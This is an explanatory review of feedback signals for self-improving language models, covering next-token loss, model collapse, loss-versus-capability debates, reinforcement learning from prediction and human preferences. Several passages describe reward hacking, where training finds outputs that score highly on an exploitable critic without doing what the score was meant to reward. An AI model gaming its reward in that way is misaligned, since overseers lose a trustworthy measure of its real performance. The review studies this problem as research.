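# Feedback signals for self-improving language models: next-token loss, human preferences, reward models, AI judges and machine-checked rewards

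## What does feedback have to do for a language model to improve itself?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers first train it on human writing, and later on feedback about its own output. In self-improvement, the model's outputs from one round of training become, or shape, the data for the next. This is appealing partly because expert labels are slow and expensive to collect. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) add in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* that once a model performs about as well as the people judging it, it may have little left to learn from their judgments.

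Any self-improvement loop depends on a feedback signal, a measurement that ranks some outputs above others. The signals in use include a model's error in predicting recorded text, ratings by people or other models, and the results of programs that check proofs or run test suites.

### Tokens, pretraining and reinforcement learning

A language model processes text in chunks called tokens, often a word or part of one. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To generate text, it starts from a prompt, picks a next token using these probabilities, appends it, and repeats. The resulting text is called a completion. The idea long predates computers that could use it. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) traces it to Markov and then to Shannon, who treated single characters as tokens and used a look-up table instead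 of a neural network.

In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its parameters, the numbers inside the network, so that it gives more probability to whichever token actually came next. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, puts the usual amount at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more. The quantity that training pushes down is the next-token loss, the average negative log-probability of the true next token:

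loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here x₁ to x_T are the tokens of the text and p is the model's probability. A token that the model gave a probability of 1/2 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one that it gave a probability of 1/100 adds 4.6. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so it would be 2 for a model that gave every token a probability of 1/2, and 100 for a model that gave every token a probability of 1/100.

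A model at this stage does little more than continue text. Lambert prompts one, Llama 3.1 405B Base, with the opening of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, which went through further training, names Bush, gives the dates of both terms and stops.

Much of that further training is reinforcement learning. The learner acts, receives a number called a reward, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. It has no recorded answer to copy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that learns by trial and error when to switch a heater on or off. It earns +1 whenever the temperature is within two degrees of 70°F and nothing otherwise. At first it switches the heater at random, but after many attempts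 it learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold. The rule it uses to choose an action based on the temperature is called a policy.

For a language model, the policy is the model itself, which assigns probabilities to possible outputs. The prompt takes the place of the temperature reading, and the whole completion counts as one action, usually with a single reward at the end. This provides much less feedback per piece of text than pretraining does. A 500-token answer in a pretraining corpus supplies 500 targets, one per position, while an answer of the same length that the model writes in the standard reinforcement-learning setup receives one number.

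### One round of the loop

Yang and colleagues describe a round of self-improvement as three steps. The model generates candidate outputs for a set of prompts, something scores them, and an optimiser uses the scored outputs to update the model's parameters. The updated model then generates the next batch. The score can be a number, a ranking of one output over another, or a decision to keep or drop an output, and its format largely determines the kind of update.

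STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) is about the simplest working example. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes it as a loop in which the model answers a set of questions, the procedure discards every answer with a reward of zero, and the model trains on the rest with the ordinary next-token objective before answering again. The reward guides the model's improvement by determining which answers it trains on.

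Suppose a model answers 17 × 24 with the correct 408 on 40 percent of tries and with 398 on the other 60 percent. If an engineer samples 100 answers and trains a successor on them without filtering, the successor learns the same mixture and is also right about 40 percent of the time.

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) give the general argument in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. Call the current model's distribution over outputs Q and the successor's R. The successor's expected loss on samples from Q is

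H(Q) + KL(Q‖R)

The first term is the entropy of the current outputs, which does not depend on the successor. The second is the KL divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another and is zero only when the two match. So the best successor under this objective is R = Q, an exact copy.

Real samples are finite, which makes things slightly worse. Diversity can be measured as one minus the sum of the squared probabilities, which is 0.48 in the arithmetic example. If each successor exactly reproduces the frequencies in N samples from its predecessor, each round removes on average 1/N of the remaining diversity, or one percent when N is 100. After enough rounds, only one answer is left. Which one is left is random, and the probability that it is 408 is 0.4, its starting share.

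If we add a check that discards every answer except 408 and leave the rest of the loop unchanged, the successor trains only on the roughly 40 correct answers and becomes more likely to answer 408.

### The observer outside and the proxy inside

Multiplication is an easy case because its answers can be checked. Tom Schaul, a researcher at Google DeepMind, considers the general problem of what an agent would need to keep improving without any outside input in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024).

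The agent, here a language model, is inside a closed system with no inputs or outputs. An observer outside the system assesses the agent's performance, and the observer's intent defines what counts as good. The observer may watch the agent, or copy it and test the copy, but cannot send a verdict back because that would be an input. The agent therefore has to learn from a proxy, a measurable signal inside the system that stands in for what the observer wants. When the agent's outputs feed back as its inputs and everything happens in language, Schaul calls the process Socratic learning, after Socrates, who worked through conversation and collected no observations.

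Few developers would give up all intervention like this, and Schaul expects that anyone who builds a superhuman system will keep checking on it and intervening. The strict setting is useful because it shows how much the proxy has to do without human intervention.

Schaul argues that an agent in a closed system can master any desired capability if three conditions hold.

The first is feedback, which must carry enough information to learn from and must agree with the observer's assessment throughout. Schaul considers the most common pitfall to be a poorly designed critic or reward function that becomes exploitable over time.

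A self-improving agent also needs coverage. It decides what data it learns from, so it has to keep producing varied outputs across everything the observer cares about. Good feedback does not guarantee this, because even a perfect checker would have nothing to reward if the model in the arithmetic example never produced 408.

The last condition is scale, meaning enough memory and computing power. Schaul mostly sets it aside, reasoning that a shortage of either may be temporary.

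Most of what follows depends on the feedback condition. In reinforcement learning, an agent that behaves badly earns less reward and changes its behaviour, but as Schaul writes, "what can self-correct is behaviour given feedback, but not feedback itself". Suppose Lambert's thermostat is next to a lamp, so its sensor reads three degrees too warm. With more training, the learner gets more reliable at holding the reading at 70°F, and it collects full reward while the room is at 67°F. A person in the room can tell that it is too cold, and that person corresponds to the observer in a closed system.

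### Strict and loose senses of "closed"

Schaul strictly limits what can cross the boundary of a closed system but allows a fairly wide range of things inside it. For example, the paper counts a theorem-proving system as closed even though it contains a proof checker that people wrote.

Yang and colleagues define self-improvement more broadly in their survey. They allow teacher models, verifiers (programs that check an output by rule), reward models and other outside components, provided the loop runs automatically once someone has deployed it. They also let the model gather data from external sources, so a system that crawled new web pages every night and trained on the best of them could qualify. They describe the whole lifecycle as a closed loop, but on Schaul's definition the crawling system's loop is open because the pages come from outside. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) are looser still,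 accepting in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* that human approval may remain part of the process.

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower sense of self-improvement. It allows only a model and a set of unlabelled prompts, so every judgment has to come from the model itself. The main test uses Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which each person either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver works out which. One copy of the model proposes solutions and another marks them right or wrong. The best self-marking scheme raised the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, a Google model, from 31.0 to 44.8 percent. Training with the true answers raised it to 53.3 percent.

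In that experiment, the model's accuracy was 40.7 percent after a first round of self-marking. A second round of self-marking raised it to 43.3 percent at most. When Qi and colleagues marked the second round with the true answers instead, accuracy reached 53.2 percent. The starting model and the training method were the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the marking.

The gap varies, though. With several turns of feedback and revision, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma reached 52.8 percent on its own marking and 53.6 percent on true answers. Both models are small by 2026 standards, and the puzzles are a single, well-defined kind of task.

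Zenil and colleagues define a closed loop differently. They consider a loop closed to the extent that its targets, evidence and evaluators all come from the same family of models, with no independent test of correctness. A program that learns chess by playing itself is therefore not closed, because the rules of chess determine who won. A loop with a proof checker is not closed either. They worry more about losing outside checks on correctness than about removing people from the loop.

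Whether closed loops work depends on which of these definitions of "closed" applies. A theorem-proving loop is closed by Schaul's definition but open by Qi's and Zenil's. The rest of this comparison uses a definition close to Schaul's, in which a closed loop receives no new human judgments or outside data after it starts. It may keep using anything its builders installed beforehand, including a proof checker or a frozen reward model. The second-round result above is a good reason to treat the scorer's independence from the model as a separate question.

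### Five tests for a signal

Schaul's argument yields five questions to put to any feedback signal.

- Is it *grounded*? Something that the model's output cannot sway, such as recorded text or a proof checker, fixes the score.
- Is it *aligned*? It ranks outputs as the people the system is meant to serve would rank them on reflection.
- Is it *informative*? It arrives often enough, clearly enough and soon enough for the model to learn from it.
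- Is it *available without people*? The loop can go on computing it after the last human rater has gone home.
- Is it *hard to exploit*? Training cannot easily find outputs that score well and that people would reject.

The third test rests on simple arithmetic. If a model solves a hard problem once in 10,000 tries and each round samples eight attempts, the chance of at least one success in a round is about 0.08 percent. Nearly every round returns eight zeros, which give the optimiser no basis for ranking one attempt above another. Eight successes would be equally useless. As Yang and colleagues note, the reward carries little information when prompts are too easy or too hard. More computing power helps with hard problems, since thousands of attempts would eventually produce a success.

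Alignment and resistance to exploitation are nearly the same test on ordinary outputs, but they differ under training, because training searches for whatever scores highest. A scorer might agree with people on 99 of every 100 typical answers and rate the hundredth far too high, and training then tends to produce more answers like the hundredth. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets a high score without doing what the score was meant to reward. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) reports the problem across human preferences, AI feedback and machine-checked rewards, so no type of signal resists exploitation just because of its type. Pu and colleagues also point to work on self-updating systems in which the score for accepting an update can rise while externally measured correctness falls.

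A signal can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a user might ask a medical chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe to take with the blood thinner warfarin. The combination raises the risk of serious bleeding, but the training text might contain an old forum thread where somebody replied that it should be fine. Next-token loss on that thread is grounded, because nothing the model writes can change the recorded reply. But it is misaligned, because the loss falls as the model gives more probability to dangerous advice.

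A pharmacist who reads each answer would supply a far better aligned signal, but too slowly for the loop to use. If the loop generates a million answers overnight and the pharmacist spends one minute on each, marking them takes more than eight years of full-time work.

Schaul argues that no training method for language models in use in 2024 had feedback good enough for Socratic learning. Next-token loss is grounded, but it is poorly aligned with how people use the models and cannot extrapolate beyond the training data. Human preferences are aligned by definition, but a system that needs them is not closed. A reward model, a network trained on human comparisons to score any output, can run inside a closed system, but Schaul expects it to be exploitable, possibly misaligned in the long run, and weak on text unlike its training data. Feedback from AI judges, language models that grade outputs,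 is also exploitable, especially if the inputs shift. Well-defined, grounded measures exist in language, but often only for narrow tasks, so Schaul proposes collecting a great many of them as scored games.

Schaul's position paper makes these judgments in a few sentences and reports no experiments, so they are best read as predictions. The remark about narrow tasks is the most open to challenge from later evidence, because Lambert's timeline of the field places the rise of machine-checked rewards in 2025, the year after Schaul wrote.

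## Why is predicting the next token not enough?

Next-token loss is the oldest signal in this comparison, and pretraining still relies on it almost entirely. Schaul accepts that it is grounded but objects that it matches poorly with how people use language models and cannot take a model beyond its training data. A short mathematical argument supports each objection. As evidence in the signal's favour, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models began to produce new mathematics as this loss fell.

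### Cross-entropy and recorded text

The loss on a particular text is an estimate of a more general quantity, cross-entropy. For a given context, let P(x) be the share of texts that continue with token x, and Q(x) the probability that the model gives to x. The cross-entropy is

H(P, Q) = −Σ P(x) log Q(x) = H(P) + KL(P‖Q)

The entropy H(P) comes from the variety among writers. Only the KL term depends on the model, so the expected loss is lowest when the model's probabilities exactly match the frequencies in the text, and making them more or less confident doesn't improve it. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. This property makes next-token loss hard to exploit during training.

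Recent publications, including Raschka's *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), often call this loss log-perplexity. Its unit is the nat. Raschka explains in a separate note on perplexity that base-2 logarithms give the loss in bits per token. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

If a model gives a token probability p, a coding scheme can store that token in about −log₂ p bits. This is the token's loss measured in bits, so a better predictor is also a better compressor. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, builds on this equivalence to argue that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large corpus. Arithmetic shows why this is plausible. Textbooks nearly always continue "17 × 24 =" with 408, so a model that can multiply will predict them better than one that has only learned to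 expect a number.

The signal is grounded, because nothing the model generates can alter recorded text. It is also cheap, since nobody has to rate anything.

### When most of the texts are wrong

Matching the frequencies in text is a good goal only if the text is right. Suppose, for illustration, that 70 percent of the texts that ask for the capital of Australia go on to say Sydney, and 30 percent say Canberra. The model with the lowest possible loss gives Sydney 0.7 and Canberra 0.3. Its expected loss at that position is

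−0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 = 0.61 nats

A second model has learned the correct answer and gives Canberra 0.99, leaving 0.01 for Sydney. Its expected loss is

−0.7 ln 0.01 − 0.3 ln 0.99 = 3.23 nats

The first model has a perplexity of 1.8 and the second has a perplexity of 25. If an engineer kept training the second model on these texts, the updates would on average move it towards Sydney, until it gave the wrong answer 70 percent of the time. More text of the same kind would not help, because it would only make the model's estimate of that 70 percent more precise.

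However, a language model predicts each token from everything before it, so it can learn different frequencies for different kinds of text. If encyclopaedias almost always give Canberra as Australia's capital, a model with low loss will also predict Canberra when the context looks like an encyclopaedia. To predict well, it has to learn which sources tend to be right, and a careful prompt can then get the better answer. This is a large part of why pretrained models are useful.

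Giving the model a better context to imitate has limits. A casually worded question resembles a forum post, and next-token loss does not train the model to answer it as an encyclopaedia would. For a question that no source answers correctly, such as an open problem in mathematics, there is no better context to imitate. A model may still be able to work out the answer, but next-token loss on existing text would not reward it for doing so.

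### A model's own text gives no direction

Schaul's second complaint is about what happens when the recorded text runs out. A self-improving model could write more text and train on that, but the targets for the next-token loss would then come from the model itself. The previous section showed that the best successor under this objective is an exact copy. The individual updates lead to the same conclusion.

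Training adjusts the parameters θ along the gradient of log p(x), the direction that makes the text x more probable. If x comes from the model itself, each possible x turns up with probability p(x), so the average gradient is

E[∇ log p(x)] = Σ p(x) × ∇p(x)/p(x) = Σ ∇p(x) = ∇ Σ p(x) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of all the samples a model could draw sum to one whatever its parameters are, so the gradient of that sum is zero. Each sample pushes the model towards repeating it, but these pushes cancel when averaged over all the samples the model could have drawn.

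For example, the model from the previous section answers 17 × 24 with 408, which is correct, on 40 percent of tries and with 398 on the rest. Suppose a single parameter controls the choice, with higher values favouring 408. With the usual formula for turning a parameter into a probability, each sample of 408 pushes the parameter up by 0.6 and each sample of 398 pushes it down by 0.4. The average push is 0.4 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0, because 408 gets a larger push per sample but appears less often.

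Any actual batch will be slightly off. Out of 100 samples, the number of 408s typically falls between 35 and 45. A batch with 45 gives an average push of 0.45 × 0.6 − 0.55 × 0.4 = +0.05, and a batch with 35 gives −0.05. The next batch comes from the updated model, so nothing corrects the error. The weights move at random, and this drift eventually leaves a single answer.

If we multiply each push by a reward of 1 for 408 and 0 for 398, the average becomes 0.4 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.24, and the model moves steadily towards the correct answer. All of the direction in this example comes from the reward. Most reinforcement learning for language models is based on this product of reward and gradient.

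The cancellation depends on sampling from the model's own probabilities. Many systems sample at a low temperature, a setting that favours the likelier tokens. At a temperature of 0.5, the model in the example would produce 408 only 31 percent of the time, and the average push would be −0.09, towards 398. A loop with low-temperature sampling therefore pushes the model towards the answer to which it already gave the highest probability, which in this case is the wrong one.

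### Model collapse

Language models trained over many rounds on model-generated text can drift away from the original data, a problem known as model collapse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then repeatedly trained a new model on text generated by the previous one. The ninth-generation model responded to a prompt about medieval church building with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

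They distinguish an early stage, in which the models lose rare material, from a late stage, in which the output has little variety and little resemblance to the original data. Rare material goes first because a finite sample can miss it. Suppose a correct but unusual continuation appears in one text out of 1,000, and each generation trains on 1,000 samples from the last. The chance that a generation's sample lacks the continuation is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 percent. A model that only counted frequencies would then give it zero probability, and no later generation could recover it. A neural network generalises from similar text and may keep a little probability on it, so it loses the continuation more slowly.

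These experiments mostly replaced the data at each round, which is harsher than what developers do. In the original study, keeping 10 percent of the human text made the damage much smaller. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) compared replacement with accumulation, where each generation trains on the original data plus everything generated since. For linear regression, which is simple enough to solve exactly, the error under replacement grows in proportion to the number of rounds, reaching ten times the initial error after ten rounds. Under accumulation, it never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the initial error. The paper's experiments with language models showed the same contrast.

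That result is reassuring about the web, where new synthetic text is added to old human text without replacing it. But it shows only that the damage is limited, not that the model improves. Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) found in *Strong Model Collapse* that when a fixed share of the training data is synthetic, even one part in a thousand, adding more data can eventually stop reducing the error. Their result also comes from a simplified regression model, and it concerns unfiltered, uncorrected synthetic data.

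Both later papers are consistent with the zero-gradient argument. The human text in the mixture gives the loss a real target, which keeps the model near the human distribution, while the generated text adds noise around that target. A self-improvement loop could keep a copy of its original corpus and still count as closed, and the copy would protect it from the worst of the collapse. To improve on the corpus, the loop needs a way to separate good samples from bad ones.

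### What a falling loss predicts

The loss on human text is still a good guide to a model's ability. The strongest evidence comes from Pachocki's post of November 22, 2026, which gives the loss of successive OpenAI base models, meaning models that have only been pretrained. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, GPT-4 had one of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between about 0.68 and 0.70.

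A fall from 0.99 to 0.76 is larger than it looks because the loss is an average of logarithms. The typical probability of the correct next token rose from 37 to 47 percent. Over a passage of 100 tokens, the difference adds up to 23 nats, so the later model would give the whole passage about ten billion times more probability.

A small change in average loss can also hide large changes on a few tokens. Much of any program consists of brackets, repeated names and standard phrases that every recent model predicts well. Suppose one token in 100 depends on a difficult inference, and a new model raises its probability from 0.01 to 0.5. The average loss falls by only 0.04, even though the new model makes the inference half the time and the old one almost never did. The average also doesn't show which inferences improved. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*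 (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the same data two days after OpenAI's post. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that OpenAI measured 13 models on a fixed set of its own code, held out of training. They fitted two straight lines to the results and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast.

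The cause of the bend is less clear. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research at once, along with computing power it had been unable to use. If so, the steep part is partly a catch-up and may not continue. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out data, though the blog calls an artefact unlikely.

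OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which makes the two models' losses per token hard to compare. Suppose one tokenizer cuts a file into 1,000 tokens and a model has a loss of 0.91 nats per token, for a total of 910 nats. If a second tokenizer cuts the same file into 900 longer tokens, a model that predicts the file equally well has a loss of about 1.01 nats per token. A switch to longer tokens would therefore make a newer model look worse than it is. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters or bytes instead removes the problem.

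In *LLMs on the Line* (2025), Mayilvahanan and colleagues studied how a model's pretraining loss relates to its results on other tasks. According to the summary of their finding in *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), models with the same pretraining loss have the same capabilities as long as the pretraining data stay fixed, even if the models differ in size, training settings, architecture or tokenizer.

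The condition about the data matters because two models might reach the same average loss, one on a corpus rich in mathematics and the other on fan fiction, and we wouldn't expect them to solve the same problems. Lourie and colleagues also cite their earlier work, in which only 39 percent of tasks improved reliably as models grew. Task performance is more closely linked to loss than to model size, but the link to loss is specific to a particular corpus.

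### Equal loss, unequal ability

Less than two weeks after OpenAI's post, Anthropic's chief science officer replied with Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. The objection is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. The post compares losses with a capability index, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces these figures for OpenAI's models:

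| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The loss barely changed from GPT-4o to o3, but the score rose by 22 points. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less. According to oaoage, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss as one another but scored 130, 133 and 140.

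These numbers do not contradict Pachocki's, because the table gives the losses of the base models but the scores of the finished ones. GPT-4o and o3 started from base models with almost equal losses, so the gap in their scores comes from later training. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 make a fairer comparison, since neither had the intensive training on reasoning that OpenAI gave to o1 and o3. Of those two, the model with the lower loss scores 10 points higher.

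According to Raschka, pretraining gives a model knowledge and later training lets it access that knowledge, which fits both sets of figures. Don't Worry About the Vase interprets OpenAI's curve similarly. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are almost three years apart and have nearly the same loss, so almost all of the large improvement between them must have come from training after pretraining.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much of the progress in open-weight models is not explained by lower next-token loss. Ivanov took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and fitted their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, to a linear function of the base model's loss and the release date. Loss and release date together explained about 90 percent of the variation in scores. At a fixed loss,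 scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52 percent of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open-weight models overall (confidence interval 35 to 75 percent).

The date in this fit stands for everything that improved over those 18 months apart from the loss, so the figure does not measure reinforcement learning alone. Nineteen models is also a small sample, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models. One doubt about OpenAI's data is that recent models train on more code and so do better on a test made of code. Ivanov addressed this by also calculating the loss on web text and on miscellaneous documents, and the result hardly changed.

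Measuring the loss of the finished model instead would not solve the problem, because the loss can get worse as the model improves in the way people want. In the Canberra example, suppose a developer rewards correct answers until the model gives Canberra a probability of 0.99. Users now get the right answer, but the loss on the original texts has risen from 0.61 to 3.23.

In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100 models with 1 or 4 billion parameters from scratch and followed them through every stage of training. They report that, after the later stages, a lower loss does not consistently mean better answers, largely because these models' probabilities no longer match the frequencies in text. Scores from a separate reward model tracked accuracy much better, with correlations of about 0.62 to 0.84 on most tasks. The comparison slightly favors the reward model, since the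 experiment used it only to grade the models and never trained them to raise its scores.

The kind of training data also matters. In one *EvoLM* experiment, a 1-billion-parameter model trained only on general web text solved 6 percent of a set of grade-school mathematics problems after fine-tuning. When Qi, Nie and colleagues trained it on 50 billion tokens of mathematical text before the fine-tuning, it solved 19 percent, even though its results on general next-token tasks had declined. Increasing the amount of web text from 80 to 320 billion tokens helped much less, raising mathematics accuracy only from 15 to 17 percent when the majority answer from 16 attempts was used.

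Even with the data fixed, the base model with the lowest loss is not always the best one to train further. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) varied weight decay, a setting that shrinks the parameters slightly at every step of pretraining. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, a weight decay of 0.5 gave the lowest loss, but 1.0 gave the best results after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. For an OLMo-2 model of the same size trained for much longer, 0.1 gave the lowest loss and 0.3 gave the best results after fine-tuning.

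*LLMs on the Line* found that equal loss means equal capability in models straight after pretraining. Han and colleagues measured how well models learned something new afterwards, so the two findings need not conflict. The effect Han and colleagues found may also shrink in larger models. In the largest model they tested, with 4 billion parameters, a weight decay of 1.0 was best by both measures.

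Pachocki published the figures to propose that AI companies agree on limits to how low the loss may go before they can show adequate control of their models. That would turn a research measurement into a target. Because the loss is a proper scoring rule, a model cannot gain by misreporting its predictions, but a company could still choose settings that make the loss look worse. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be arbitrarily capable. Kaplan raises a less extreme version of this worry and also warns that a limit on loss would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

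### Turning prediction into a reward

Several groups have tried to combine next-token prediction with reinforcement learning, which supplies what prediction lacks. Recorded text is plentiful and grounded. If a model could earn rewards by predicting it, reinforcement learning would no longer depend on collections of problems with known answers. Two papers from 2025 reward prediction in different ways.

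In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), Dong and colleagues at Microsoft had a language model write out its reasoning (a chain of thought) before predicting the next token of a text. The model made several attempts at each position. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if the predicted token matched the actual next token and 0 otherwise, and training made the reasoning that led to matches more likely. A smaller model first picked out the positions that were hard to predict, because easy tokens, such as a closing bracket, don't need reasoning.

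Dong and colleagues started with a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and used text from competition mathematics. On the hardest tokens, accuracy rose from about 20 percent for ordinary prediction to about 24 percent for prediction with reasoning. Before the new training, asking the model to think first cut its accuracy to a few percent. This need for practice may help explain why the gain is compatible with Pachocki's remark, reported by overfeed.news, that chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity. The measures also differ, because Dong and colleagues counted how often the top prediction was correct, while perplexity depends on the average log-probability.

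Hatamizadeh and colleagues at Nvidia use a finer-grained reward in *RLP* (2025), short for reinforcement learning pretraining. They compare two probabilities for the recorded token, one from the model after it has written a chain of thought and one from a slowly updated copy of the model that goes straight to the prediction:

reward = log p(token | context, thought) − log p(token | context)

If the copy gives the recorded token a probability of 0.2 and the model gives it 0.5 after thinking, the reward is ln 2.5, or about 0.92. A thought that makes the prediction worse earns a negative reward. Every position provides a usable signal, even when the model's top guess is wrong, so this design avoids the long runs of zero rewards that make hard problems uninformative. With a 12-billion-parameter Nvidia model, the method raised the average score on a group of mathematics and science benchmarks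 from 42.8 to 61.3 percent.

A model can learn more from a passage by making many different attempts to explain it, whereas pretraining would use the passage once. The training loop needs only a stored corpus, so it can run without people. However, it takes a lot of compute, because the model may write hundreds of tokens of reasoning to predict one.

The methods resolve neither of Schaul's complaints. They still need recorded text, and if the model wrote the text itself, a correct prediction would show only that the model is consistent with itself. The reward also depends only on the prediction, so faulty reasoning that leads to the recorded token gets the same reward as sound reasoning.

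In one respect, the all-or-nothing reward matches what people want less well than ordinary next-token loss does. In the Australian example, always answering Sydney gets an average reward of 0.7, always answering Canberra gets 0.3, and mixing the two gets something in between, so the best strategy is to answer Sydney every time. Ordinary next-token training would at least have kept Canberra at 30 percent. The reward in *RLP* avoids this fault because it uses log-probabilities, but its best achievable prediction is still the 70–30 split unless the context offers some clue about which texts are reliable. On the forum thread about ibuprofen and warfarin, a model that reasoned its way to the correct warning would get nothing under the all-or-nothing reward, because the warning would not match the recorded reply.

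## Why can human preferences not run a loop on their own?

A pharmacist shown the forum reply about ibuprofen and warfarin beside a correct warning would pick the warning. Developers have trained language models on such choices for years, mostly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Schaul calls human preferences "aligned by definition" but rules them out for a closed loop. The objection to using them in a closed loop is well supported, but the evidence gives less support to the claim that they are aligned by definition.

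### How developers collect preferences

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to help train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. Ranking is an efficient way to collect pairwise comparisons, since a ranking of nine answers contains 36 of them. Contractors also rated overall quality from 1 to 7 and flagged faults such as harmful advice. OpenAI fitted a reward model to the rankings and trained the language model to score well on it.

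The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a GPT-3 model of the same size 85 percent of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should stick to a supplied text, InstructGPT invented facts at a rate of 21 percent, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. Human preferences carry information that next-token loss lacks about what people want.

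Comparisons are popular partly because people use rating scales differently. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) collected aesthetic judgments in both formats. On a scale from 1 to 5, annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of 1s and 5s ranged from 10 to 81 percent. Pairwise choices produced rankings closer to the group's consensus, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.92, compared with 0.71 to 0.87 for ratings. But a comparison doesn't show whether either option was good. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also cites evidence that preferences can be inconsistent between types of feedback.

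A company with a popular product can also use its customers' reactions, such as a thumbs up or down. These are free, but customers usually react to a single answer instead of comparing two, and most never click. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's chatbot give a heart to about one message in 1,000.

### Four million answers

A reinforcement-learning run of 1,000 steps, with 512 prompts per step and 8 answers per prompt, would produce 4,096,000 answers. One person marking an answer a minute would need about 68,000 hours to get through them, or 34 years at 2,000 hours a year.

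More raters would shorten each step, but the steps have to run in order because each step's answers come from the model that the previous step produced. A team of 40 would need 102 minutes per step and about 43 forty-hour weeks for the whole run. Even with 4,096 raters available day and night, the marking would take about 17 hours.

InstructGPT's contractors ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts, and the reward model scored all later answers. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, continues to get human feedback from its customers. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor collects billions of tokens of user interactions with the current model, converts the users' responses into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases the result. A cycle takes about five hours. In a live comparison between versions, the updated model's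 edits stayed in users' code 2.28 percent more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent.

A product with enough users can overcome the labour shortage, at least for short tasks. Cursor's users currently respond within an hour of a suggested edit. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer as models work alone for longer, but each response should be more informative because it will be about a finished piece of work.

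Even if human ratings were free and instant, the loop could not run on its own, because the ratings would still come from people outside it, and learning would stop when those people stopped rating.

### What "by definition" assumes

The intent of Schaul's observer sets the standard, so the observer's carefully considered choice between two outputs cannot be misaligned. But the people who supply training data are rarely the observer, and they rarely have long to think. Their choices are aligned only if their quick reactions match their considered judgment, they want what other users want, and they can tell which output is better.

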